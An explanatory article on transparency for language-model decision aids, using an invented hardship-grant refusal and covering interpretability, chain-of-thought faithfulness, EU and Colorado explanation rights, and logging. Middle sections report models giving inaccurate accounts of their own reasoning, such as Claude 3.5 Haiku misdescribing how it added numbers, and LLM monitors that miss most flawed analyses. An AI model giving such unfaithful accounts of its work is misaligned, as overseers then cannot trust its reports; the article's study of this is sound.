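# Algorithmic transparency frameworks for black-box language models in decision-making

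## What users can see of a chatbot's reasoning

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that people who use, regulate or are affected by an algorithm should be able to see what influences its decisions. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces answers one short piece at a time. The principle is hard to apply to chatbots because users can read the input and output but can't see how the model gets from one to the other. Legge (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, identifies decisions about loan applications, hospital beds and job interviews as cases where this lack of visibility can do harm. Such a decision usually involves a developer, which trains the model, and a deployer, such as a bank or a council, which puts it to use. The person the decision is about, called the affected person, may never see the chatbot.

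Concern about opaque automated decisions is older than the phrase "algorithmic transparency". Large American stores and finance companies began scoring credit applicants by statistical formula in the late 1950s, and most of the largest US banks and card issuers were doing so by the end of the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 because it feared that growing databases could harm consumers invisibly, and the U.S. Congress' *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* covered the reasons lenders owe to applicants they reject. These laws let people correct their credit histories, but the scoring formulas stayed secret. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) described scores that neither consumers nor regulators could fully understand, challenge or audit,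 and cited a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at different credit bureaus. Nicholas Diakopoulos used the phrase "algorithmic transparency" in Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), a report he signed in December 2013, though some accounts credit it to a later article, *Algorithmic Transparency in the News Media* (Diakopoulos and Koliska, 2017), which appeared online in 2016. The advocacy group EPIC (2017) dates its own campaign for "Algorithmic Transparency" to 2015.

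### An invented case: the hardship grant

In a hypothetical case, a council pays hardship grants to residents with savings of no more than 6,000. A caseworker gives the council's chatbot an applicant's file and asks whether to pay. The chatbot advises refusing, because the applicant's savings of 6,200 are over the limit.

Both figures are correct, but the advice leaves out the council's rule that back-payments of disability benefit do not count as savings. The applicant's savings include a back-payment of 500, so countable savings are 6,200 − 500 = 5,700, and the applicant qualifies.

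The caseworker sees one clear sentence on screen, with a number, a threshold and a conclusion that follows from them. Nothing in the sentence indicates that a rule is missing.

### Why the model is a black box

Secrecy is part of the obstacle. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had 117 million of them, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion. Some developers publish their weights, some give partial access, and others give none. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) notes that major developers also keep their training data and methods secret for commercial reasons. A council that rents a closed-weight model can only send it text and receive text back.

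Diakopoulos observed in the Columbia Journalism Review report that a black box has "two little openings", its input and its output, and that an investigator can build a theory of what happens inside by varying the input and watching the output. The theory can be wrong. Reporters at ProPublica collected thousands of emails from the 2012 Obama campaign and concluded that in one instance it was targeting people by age. They learned after the election that the campaign had used donation history, which correlated with age. A chatbot's user can control the input, which the reporters could not do, so the user's inference is safer but may still be wrong.

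Publishing a model's weights would end the secrecy around them but leave the harder problem of interpreting them. The weights store what the model has learned as numbers, with no link to the documents it learned from, so nobody could search them for a passage about, for example, disability back-payments. Running the model produces intermediate values called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as long lists of numbers that are difficult to decode. Anthropic develops the Claude models and has all their weights, so access alone does not remove the difficulty, and a model can be a black box even to the people who built it.

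Researchers can sometimes identify the reason for a model's answer from its internal activity. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use as their benchmark an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked one of the Claude models for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tested whether the first feature stood for Texas, because if it had not, the swap should not have changed the answer to another state's capital. The method required a great deal of human work for each prompt, as well as a second model trained to imitate the first using components the researchers could inspect. The features they altered belonged to the imitation,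 which leaves some doubt about whether the original model works the same way.

Anthropic's newer tool is meant to be easier to read. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short English description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. Anthropic says the descriptions, though fluent, can be wrong. A reader can catch invented details about the prompt by checking the prompt, but claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify. Šekrst and Geld object to using reconstruction as the criterion, because a description can hold enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. They accept that the tool's main case studies had separate support. In one of them, researchers changed a description of a planned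 rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the difference back into activations, and got the model to end its line on "mouse" about half the time. This intervention is decent evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme, and the readability of the description adds nothing to that evidence.

### Four levels of access

Most people who rely on a chatbot will never see its activations. What they do see is further from the computation, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into four levels.

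| Level | What it contains | What can be lost or distorted on the way to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal computation | Activations and the causal paths through them | Nothing, though few people can interpret it |
| 2. Raw reasoning trace | The text the model writes before its answer, also called its chain of thought | Factors that drove the answer but never reached the text |
| 3. Processed trace | A summary or filtered version that the provider shows in place of the raw trace | Hedging, backtracking and self-correction; the summary may also overstate coherence or add unsupported claims |
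| 4. User-facing explanation | The reasons in the final answer or report | Closeness to the actual process, where the wording aims at clarity, policy compliance or persuasion |

The raw trace is closer to a by-product of the model's computation than a written record of it. The model generates the trace like any other text, and later words can depend on earlier ones, so the trace may well shape the answer. But much of the computation happens in the activations behind each word. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trace that puts the longest side of a triangle at 16 when the correct figure is 13, then uses 13 a few lines later without noting the correction.

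A summary of the raw trace can omit details that matter to the reader. Suppose the trace in the grant case contained the line "one deposit of 500 is from the benefits office, unclear whether it counts", and the provider's summary read "compared the applicant's savings with the limit". The summary would be accurate, but it would leave out the one line likely to make the caseworker check the rulebook. The final explanation, which gives two figures and a conclusion, also leaves out this uncertainty.

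The lower half of the table rests on less evidence than the upper half. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on the internal computation and raw traces of models with open weights, and they leave the effects of summarising to future work. Developers also differ in how much of the trace they now show. A summary could drop a hedge that was in the trace, but only comparing traces with summaries could show how often this happens in a given product.

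### Plausible, faithful and verifiable

People ask several things of an explanation at once, and three of them need separate words.

An explanation is plausible when it convinces a reader. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), it can be plausible even if it is wrong or does not reflect the model's reasoning. Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a lay reader, whom technical vocabulary may persuade, with a doctor who spots the flaw behind it. A welfare adviser who knows the rule disregarding back-payments would find the explanation for the grant refusal unconvincing, but a caseworker in the first week of the job probably would not.

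An explanation is faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break this into conditions that are easier to test. Each step should be causally relevant. If someone could replace "savings exceed the limit" with its opposite and still get a refusal, that step did not affect the answer. The conclusion should depend on the stated reasoning, not on a hidden factor. The explanation should also be complete, naming all the critical causes. They add a fourth condition, soundness, which means that the reasoning meets the proper standards of logic or law. They do not strictly require it for faithfulness, because an accurate account of a model's bad reasoning will include its errors.

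Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation must be. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a written explanation compresses the computation, so it can omit an influence without being false about the rest. On this view, an explanation is complete enough in practice if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. Barez and colleagues also reject any demand for a one-to-one record, so the disagreement is largely about which omissions matter. The grant explanation could leave out how the model found the savings figure in the file without much consequence, but omitting that the applicant's postcode had changed the answer would matter a lot.

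Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a model's stated reasoning matches the computation behind its answer. Barez and colleagues collect many cases in which it does not, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the reasons models give for their answers help others predict their behaviour. For the best-performing models, these reasons corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. A model's stated reasons therefore carry some information, but any single one may still mislead.

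A claim is verifiable to a particular person if they can test it with the evidence, skill and time they have. The caseworker can verify that the applicant's savings are 6,200 by opening a bank statement, but cannot verify from one answer that this figure is why the model produced a refusal. The applicant has no access to the chatbot, but may know better than anyone where the 500 came from, and could find the mistake quickly if somebody showed them the calculation.

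Any one of these properties can occur without the other two. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, including a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it produced an account of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That account is plausible because children learn this method at school, but it left out the lookup, and an ordinary user cannot test it.

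A printout of every multiplication behind the grant refusal would be an explanation that is only faithful. It would describe the model exactly, but it would persuade nobody, and the caseworker could not use it. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the milder and more realistic point that a faithful explanation can be too technical to act on.

Checking the fact in a stated reason does not establish that it was the actual reason, because a claim that only has to be verifiable is easy to invent. Suppose the chatbot had said it refused because the application form runs to nine pages. The caseworker could confirm the page count in seconds, but the reason would still be absurd. It would also be unfaithful if the savings comparison had really produced the refusal.

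### What ran, why, and whether the answer is right

A caseworker who doubts the refusal might want to know which system produced it, why the system gave that answer, or whether the answer is right, and each question requires different evidence.

Records can show which version of the model ran, what instructions the council gave it, and which documents it was given. They might show that the council had loaded an old rulebook without the page on disregards, which would be a good clue to where the error came from. They would not show how the model used the pages it did have.

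An explanation is faithful if it gives the model's actual reasons for its answer. In the grant case, the explanation may well be faithful even though the answer is wrong. If the caseworker changed only the savings figure, to 5,900, and the advice switched to approval, that would be some evidence that the comparison with the limit caused the refusal, as the chatbot stated. Herrewijnen and colleagues allow for this combination of an incorrect answer and an explanation that faithfully reflects the reasoning behind it. Even a complete explanation might not help, because it covers only the causes of the answer, and a rule that never entered the computation is not one of them.

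Whether the answer is right depends on the rulebook and the bank statement, so the caseworker can check it by subtracting 500 from 6,200, without access to the model. A chatbot can also give a right answer with a misleading account of its method. For example, it can correctly answer that 36 + 59 is 95 while misdescribing how it added the numbers.

Reading the reasoning closely is a poor substitute for checking the answer, as two experiments by Li and colleagues illustrate. In the first, they asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in code. They gave the jury the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer, but it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one analysis, a model wrongly concluded that certain characters hidden in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. The functions that measure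 and copy the text all stop at the same character, so this would not happen. All three jury models accepted this analysis, while two human reviewers rejected it. Li and colleagues expect stronger models to judge better.

In the second experiment, a monitor model judged whether a false expert endorsement had swayed an answer. It was correct in all 22 cases, but so was a simple rule based only on the final answer, so the monitor's perfect score was not evidence that the reasoning traces were faithful. Most of the traces mentioned the endorsement, but seven analyses of the internal computation found no compact mechanism for its effect.

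Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a model's reasoning should state which level of access they had and mark each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. The council in the grant case had only the chatbot's explanation, so it would have to mark the link between the computation and the stated reason as assumed. It could still check the refusal itself against the rulebook and the applicant's bank statement.

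## Deciding who must be able to check what

Whether a claim can be checked depends on who is checking it, so anyone designing the council's chatbot has to decide who will check its claims before choosing what to explain. At least four people have an interest in the hardship grant, and they have access to different evidence.

| Person | What they have to decide | What they need to know | What they can check it against |
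|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Whether to follow the advice on this application | Which facts and rules the chatbot used, and which rules it left out | The applicant's file and the rulebook |
| Affected person | Whether to accept the refusal or contest it | The facts and calculation behind it, the chatbot's part in it, and how to object | Their own papers and memory |
| Auditor | Whether the system makes too many errors, or makes more of them for some groups | Versions, instructions, inputs and outcomes across many applications | A sample of past decisions, reworked by hand |
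| Regulator | Whether the council met its legal duties | Who was responsible, what the council told applicants and what it kept | Records, notices, complaints and, where the law allows, confidential material |

The affected person is the easiest of the four to forget, and may not even know that the council uses a chatbot.

### Contextual transparency

Researchers led by Mona Sloane at New York University proposed a method for working out what a system's users need to know. NYU Tandon's *Better transparency*, the engineering school's account of the work, compares the end product to a nutritional label that accompanies each result of an automated system. Three principles determine what goes on the label:

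- **Stakeholder specificity.** Interviews and surveys establish which professionals rely on the system, how they use it and what they need to know to do their jobs better.
- **System specificity.** Engineers work out what data goes in, how the result comes out, and what technical assumptions and limits lie between.
- **Transparency and outcome specificity.** Designers connect the information to a result the system ought to produce, such as a more diverse pool of job candidates.

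The team's example was LinkedIn Recruiter, where recruiters type keywords joined by AND, OR and NOT and receive a ranked list of candidates. The recruiters double-checked the rankings and often went back to change their keywords. They said the lack of transparency made it harder to recruit for diversity. The proposed label therefore has a passive part, which explains how the ranking works in general, and an active part, which changes with each search.

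This division applies well to the hardship grant. The passive part of a label could state the savings limit and the date of the rulebook. The active part could list the deposits the chatbot counted as this applicant's savings, and any it left out. Only the active part could have exposed the mistake, because the passive part would be the same whether the refusal was correct or wrong.

The label is a proposal, and the team suggests testing it with interviews, diaries and, where possible, controlled comparisons. Its first principle concerns the professionals who rely on a system. In the LinkedIn example, the interviews cover recruiters but not the candidates being ranked. A council that followed the method would also need to interview applicants and welfare advisers.

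### Four kinds of transparency in LLM-FACETS

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar idea, that transparency depends on the audience. Its open-source tool lets people evaluate language models in a web browser without programming, and distinguishes four kinds of transparency.

Epistemic transparency concerns how uncertain the model was. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability based on the text before it. For an answer of *n* tokens, the tool can average the logarithms of these probabilities:

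(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 have an average log probability of about −0.13, or a typical probability of 0.88. A low score suggests a passage worth checking. The grant refusal would probably score well, though, because "over the limit" is very predictable once the text contains savings of 6,200 and a limit of 6,000. The score reflects how expected the wording was, so a rule missing from the text can't lower it.

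Factual transparency concerns whether an answer rests on the documents the system retrieved. The tool breaks the answer into separate claims and checks each against those documents. It also scores whether the documents were relevant to the question and whether the answer addressed it. Lucas and colleagues call the claim score "faithfulness", but documents can support an answer that the model reached in some other way. The grant refusal could get full marks here too, since the bank statement supports the first figure and the rulebook supports the second, and the check does not penalise omissions because it examines only the claims an answer makes.

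Process transparency is about the evaluation itself. Evaluators often use one language model to judge another, and these judges have biases. Lucas and colleagues cite a measurement in which the order of presentation alone shifted judges' preferences by 5 to 15 percentage points. Judges also tend to favour long answers and answers from their own model family. The tool uses several judges and shows how much they disagree. Baseline grounding, the fourth kind, adds simple measures such as word overlap with a reference answer. These measures give the same result every time, so they provide a fixed comparison for the judges' scores.

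The recommended procedure is to pick the relevant kind of transparency, score it with at least two measures, and look more closely wherever the measures correlate below 0.5. Lucas and colleagues checked 18 of the tool's measures against standard software libraries. This is good evidence that the tool calculates its scores correctly, but it does not show that people who read the scores make better decisions.

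The tool is intended for a technical expert, an expert in the subject, and a compliance officer. Lucas and colleagues took these roles from the oversight provisions of the EU's AI Act and from an American risk management framework, both of which concern people inside or around the organisation. The list leaves out the affected person, which is reasonable for an audit tool, but the council could not rely on it alone to decide who needs to check what.

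### Registers and model documentation

People outside the organisation can read public registers. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for describing an algorithmic tool's purpose, the data it uses, who is responsible for it and what part people play in the decision. The government publishes the completed records. Central departments must use the standard, while councils can choose to. Developers' documentation, often called a model card, covers the model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses.

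These documents contain little information about any one answer. A caseworker might read in a register entry that the council's chatbot sometimes overlooks rules about which savings count, but would not learn whether it had done so on this application. Test results have the same limit. If the chatbot omitted a relevant rule in 3% of test cases, the caseworker could sensibly start with 3% as the estimated chance of an omission in the next case, but would still not know which refusals to reopen.

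Registers are more useful for the other people in the table. An applicant can learn from a register that the chatbot exists, and an auditor can compare its declared use with its actual use. Affected people have to rely on legal rights to get an account of their own case.

### The GDPR's right of access

In the European Union, these rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) lists the conditions that can make such a decision lawful: the person's explicit consent, a contract, or authorisation by a member state. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention and challenge the decision.

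Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether an organisation makes such decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the decisions' significance and expected consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Regulation requires the same information when an organisation collects the data, and that the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71. Recitals introduce a law but do not bind on their own, so lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to an explanation of an individual decision.

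The word "solely" makes it uncertain whether Article 22 applies in the grant case, since a caseworker made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union has read the word broadly. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the court held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where the lender gave it a determining role. The council chatbot's advice might also count as an automated decision if caseworkers nearly always adopted it. If they worked through the file themselves and sometimes disagreed with the chatbot, Article 22 would be harder to apply.

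### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the argument about explanations. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The agency had given the customer general information, but not the exact origin of the data or how it calculated the score, according to the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen. An Austrian court had already ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

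The answer was that the organisation must set out the "procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for people to tell what data about them it used, and how. The description must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm fails this test, and so, as datenschutz-notizen explains, does an account of every computational step. Either might be accurate, but the customer could not use it to find a mistake.

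The court suggested that an explanation could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, has the advantages of being short, specific to the individual case, and testable by somebody with access to the system. The press release says only that such a statement "could" be appropriate, so organisations may choose another form.

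A counterfactual can also mislead. The council could truthfully tell the applicant that the chatbot would have advised approval if their savings had been 200 lower. The applicant might then spend 200 to qualify, though they already do. The statement shows where the limit falls under the rules the chatbot applied, but doesn't show that the chatbot missed a rule.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its calculation was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their personal data where access would endanger such a secret, but the court held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which examines it, weighs the competing interests and decides how much of it the affected person may see.

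A credit agency presumably knows how its own score works, but a council that rents a chatbot can describe its procedure without being able to inspect the principles the model applied. Repeating the model's stated reasons would be risky, since they may not reflect how it reached its answer. The council could defend its decision more easily if its caseworkers did the savings calculation themselves and based the decision on the result.

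### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives a person the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of the decision, even if the decision was only partly automated. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so it would probably include the grant chatbot if the council were in the EU.

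The start date for Article 86 is less certain. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's trade body, reports that Parliament and ministers adopted a change in June 2026 that delays the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The notice does not mention Article 86.

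It is unclear whether delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 also delays the right to an explanation under Article 86. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, on market surveillance and remedies, so the right need not be delayed with the requirements. But the right only applies to systems that count as high-risk, and a deployer could argue that this category has no practical force until the requirements apply. A cautious deployer would prepare to answer requests now, especially because the GDPR may already require it to.

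From 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive also lets borrowers ask for human intervention, a review and a clear explanation of their credit assessment. According to SmarterArticles, the legal scholar Łukasz Górski observes that the directive requires only that automated processing be "involved" in the assessment, a condition easier to meet than the GDPR's "solely".

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

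The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have long required American lenders that refuse credit to either give the applicant specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. Citing internal standards or a failing score is not enough. The requirement is still fairly limited, because the regulation's official commentary lets lenders list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

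Colorado is extending duties of this sort well beyond credit. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The law replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits.

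The law applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. A recommendation can be enough, so a system can be covered even when a person makes the decision. The law excludes general-purpose chatbots whose terms forbid using them for such decisions, but only if nobody has configured or intended them for that use, so the exclusion would not help the council. The council might still fall outside the law, because the law defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", which does not obviously include a public authority.

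A deployer must tell people in advance that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also explain how to request the system's name, version and developer and the sources of the personal data, to the extent that the developer has supplied these details. The person can then correct factual errors in the data and request a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output.

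Colorado's law lets deployers withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they have done so, but in the EU an authority or court decides how much the person may see. Only Colorado's Attorney General can enforce the state law's disclosure duties, so an applicant who receives a poor explanation can complain but can't sue under that law.

The statute does not expressly require deployers to give reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's proposed *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed on 11 August 2026, would require them to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome specifically and accurately. If those reasons included a score or an inference about the person, the deployer would have to disclose it and the data behind it. A deployer would also be non-compliant if it "is not able to accurately explain" why the system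 influenced the decision. That would be a demanding standard for a language model, because repeating the model's own explanation would not show that it was accurate.

These details may change. The formal hearing is set for 26 October, and final rules are due before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A revised draft was released on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects, among other objections, to a presumption that a system influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome agreed with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion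 independently.

This is a fair point about logic, but the presumption is still defensible. Deployers can rebut it with evidence of an independent review, and they hold that evidence. Without the presumption, the applicant would have to prove what the caseworker was thinking. EPIC and two other consumer groups make the opposite objection, that the draft rules leave deployers too many ways to avoid responsibility.

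It is also unclear how strictly the state will enforce the law at first. Crenshaw quotes the department's assurance that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended because the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and organisations would be unwise to plan on a suspension.

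California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's but apply more narrowly. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making, and only businesses above certain thresholds. People covered by the rules can get more than they would in Colorado, including the parameters that produced the output and either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human.

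### Explanations that meet the duty without helping

The Colorado draft of August includes a model notice for a case similar to the hardship grant. An organisation refuses a homebuyer help with closing costs and gives the principal reason as income above the programme limit of $75,000. The council could similarly write, "Your savings are above the limit of 6,000." This is specific, in plain language and probably an accurate account of why the council refused, but it would give the applicant no sign that the refusal was wrong.

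Several researchers argue that this problem is widespread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces the point to Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who argued in 2017 that an accurate account of a decision means little if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object. SmarterArticles describes three papers from 2026 that develop the criticism. In a systematic review, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. In the second paper, Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". In the third, three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods are mathematically incapable of showing people whether a decision about them was wrong.

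Suppose a scoring model gives a typical applicant a 0.70 chance of approval and gives one particular applicant 0.10. An attribution method divides the difference among the facts in that applicant's file, perhaps −0.55 for savings and −0.05 for everything else. The sum is correct, because 0.70 − 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.10. It would still be correct if 0.10 were a badly wrong score for this applicant, because the method takes the score as given.

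*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) responds to the gap by interpreting the right to an explanation as covering any evidence that helps people understand how a decision was made, not only the output of current explanation tools. On this reading, the council could send the applicant the rulebook page on disregarded savings, which would help them more than any analysis of the model.

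The criticism is strongest against explanations given alone, but the laws pair them with other rights. Colorado's right to correct personal data would not help the grant applicant, because the figure of 6,200 is correct. Human review could help, because the reviewer has to look at the primary evidence and would have a good chance of noticing the payment from the benefits office. But the applicant has to ask for the review, and a notice that makes the refusal look impossible to challenge gives them little reason to do so.

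### Justifiability or transparency

Some philosophers argue that transparency is the wrong goal. Transparency reveals how an algorithm reached a decision, whereas justifiability means helping people understand why the decision is correct, if it is. An algorithm can be transparent without its decisions being justified. For example, an American health system used an algorithm that allocated care according to patients' expected medical costs. Knowing how the algorithm predicted costs would not have told anyone whether it was directing care to the patients who needed it most. On this view, a system that gives good reasons for its decisions serves fairness, trust and the ability to challenge decisions at least as well as a transparent one, and it need not matter whether those reasons produced the output.

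One objection is that a system's track record should count for more than its arguments. If system A is right 99% of the time and system B 80%, it seems sensible to follow A whenever they disagree, however well B argues. The reply is that a good reason can change the odds in a particular case. Suppose B points out a relevant exception, and such exceptions turn up in half of A's wrong decisions but only one in a thousand of its right ones. The chance that A is right in this case is then

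(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

So A's general reliability is a poor reason to trust it here. The disregard rule for disability back-payments is an exception of this kind. Anyone who mentioned the rule would have given the caseworker a strong reason to doubt the chatbot, however accurate it usually was.

Critics also worry that a system built to justify its decisions will produce persuasive arguments for bad ones. Defenders accept the risk but say that developers can pursue reliability and justifiability together, and that people are generally better at finding flaws in someone else's argument than at constructing a sound one themselves. That may be true of experts with time to spare. It is less reassuring when the reviewer is a new caseworker with a long queue, or when the argument has no visible flaw, as with the chatbot's explanation of the refusal.

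The case for justifiability is strong where the standard of correctness is clear, as it is for the grant, but weaker for some of the other people who need to check the system. If the council's chatbot examined savings closely only for applicants from certain postcodes, it could still give a sound justification for every refusal it recommended. An auditor would need to know what actually drove the advice to see the unfairness. The law supports this, because the Dun & Bradstreet judgment calls for the principles "actually applied", which would exclude a good argument assembled afterwards.

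### What the grant applicant should receive

The applicant needs a justification to check and an honest account of how the council reached its decision. If the caseworker had followed the chatbot's advice, a useful letter might read:

> We have refused your application for a hardship grant. A caseworker made this decision after reading advice from a chatbot, which recommended refusal. We counted the full 6,200 on your bank statement as savings, and the limit for a grant is 6,000. Our rules exclude some money from savings, including back-payments of disability benefit. Your statement shows a payment of 500 from the benefits office. If it was a back-payment of disability benefit, please tell us, because your countable savings would then be 5,700, which is within the limit. The chatbot read your application and bank statement, compared your savings with the limit, and gave your savings as its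 reason for recommending refusal. We have not tested whether this was its only reason. You can ask us for the chatbot's name, version and developer, and for a copy of the information we gave it. If you disagree with the decision, you can reply to this letter or call us, without needing to know anything about the chatbot. A different caseworker will check your bank statement against our rules and can change the decision.

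The line for payments left out is the most useful part of the letter. It appears in every letter, even when the amount is zero, so an applicant can notice an omission that the chatbot never mentioned. It may also stop the wrong letter from going out, because the caseworker has to consult the rule to fill it in.

The sentence about the chatbot's reason is deliberately cautious because the council's only evidence for that reason is the chatbot's own explanation. If the GDPR's duty applied, the council would probably have to replace that sentence with an explanation it had tested. The applicant can check the rest of the letter against a bank statement and a benefits letter. An auditor or regulator would want more, starting with proof that the chatbot was running the version and using the documents named in the council's reply.

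## Recording what ran and proving it

The applicant can ask for the chatbot's version and the information it received, but the council can supply them only if someone recorded them at the time. Hohensinner and colleagues quote a definition of data provenance as a record of "the origins and processing of data". A provenance record applies the same idea to a single answer by recording what went into it, what the chatbot produced, and what the caseworker then did.

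### The record for one answer

Suppose the applicant complains and an auditor opens this record:

| Item | Entry for the hardship grant |
|---|---|
| Model | Name and exact version, as the provider reported them |
| Serving software and hardware | Not disclosed by the provider |
| System instructions | Full text of the council's standing instructions, version 12 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, maximum length 500 tokens, no random seed |
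| User input | "Should we pay this applicant?", sent at 10:02 |
| Retrieved documents | Bank statement; rulebook, pages 1–13 of 14 |
| Tool results | Calculator: 6,200 − 6,000 = 200 over the limit |
| Output | Full text of the advice to refuse, before and after filtering |
| Human action | Caseworker opened the bank statement but not the rulebook, and refused the grant at 10:15 |

The auditor can find the likely cause in the list of documents. The chatbot received 13 of the rulebook's 14 pages, and the missing page covers disregarded savings. To find this, the auditor does not need to know the model's internals or rank the documents by their influence on the answer.

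Some systems rewrite a prompt before the model receives it, or filter the answer before the user sees it. Hohensinner and colleagues call these steps "grey zones" because a given system may or may not have them. A thorough record therefore includes the text from before and after each step.

Default logs record less than this. Amazon's Bedrock service does not log requests until the customer enables logging, according to the consultancy noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. The logs then contain the input, the output and some metadata. The council would have to record the caseworker's actions itself, and these may matter most in a dispute over whether anyone reviewed the advice.

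### Why a replay may give a different answer

Sampling is one reason an auditor who feeds the recorded input back to the chatbot may not see it make the same mistake. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely ones. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the answer should be the same every time.

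In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking one of Alibaba's Qwen models about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

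The differences start with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

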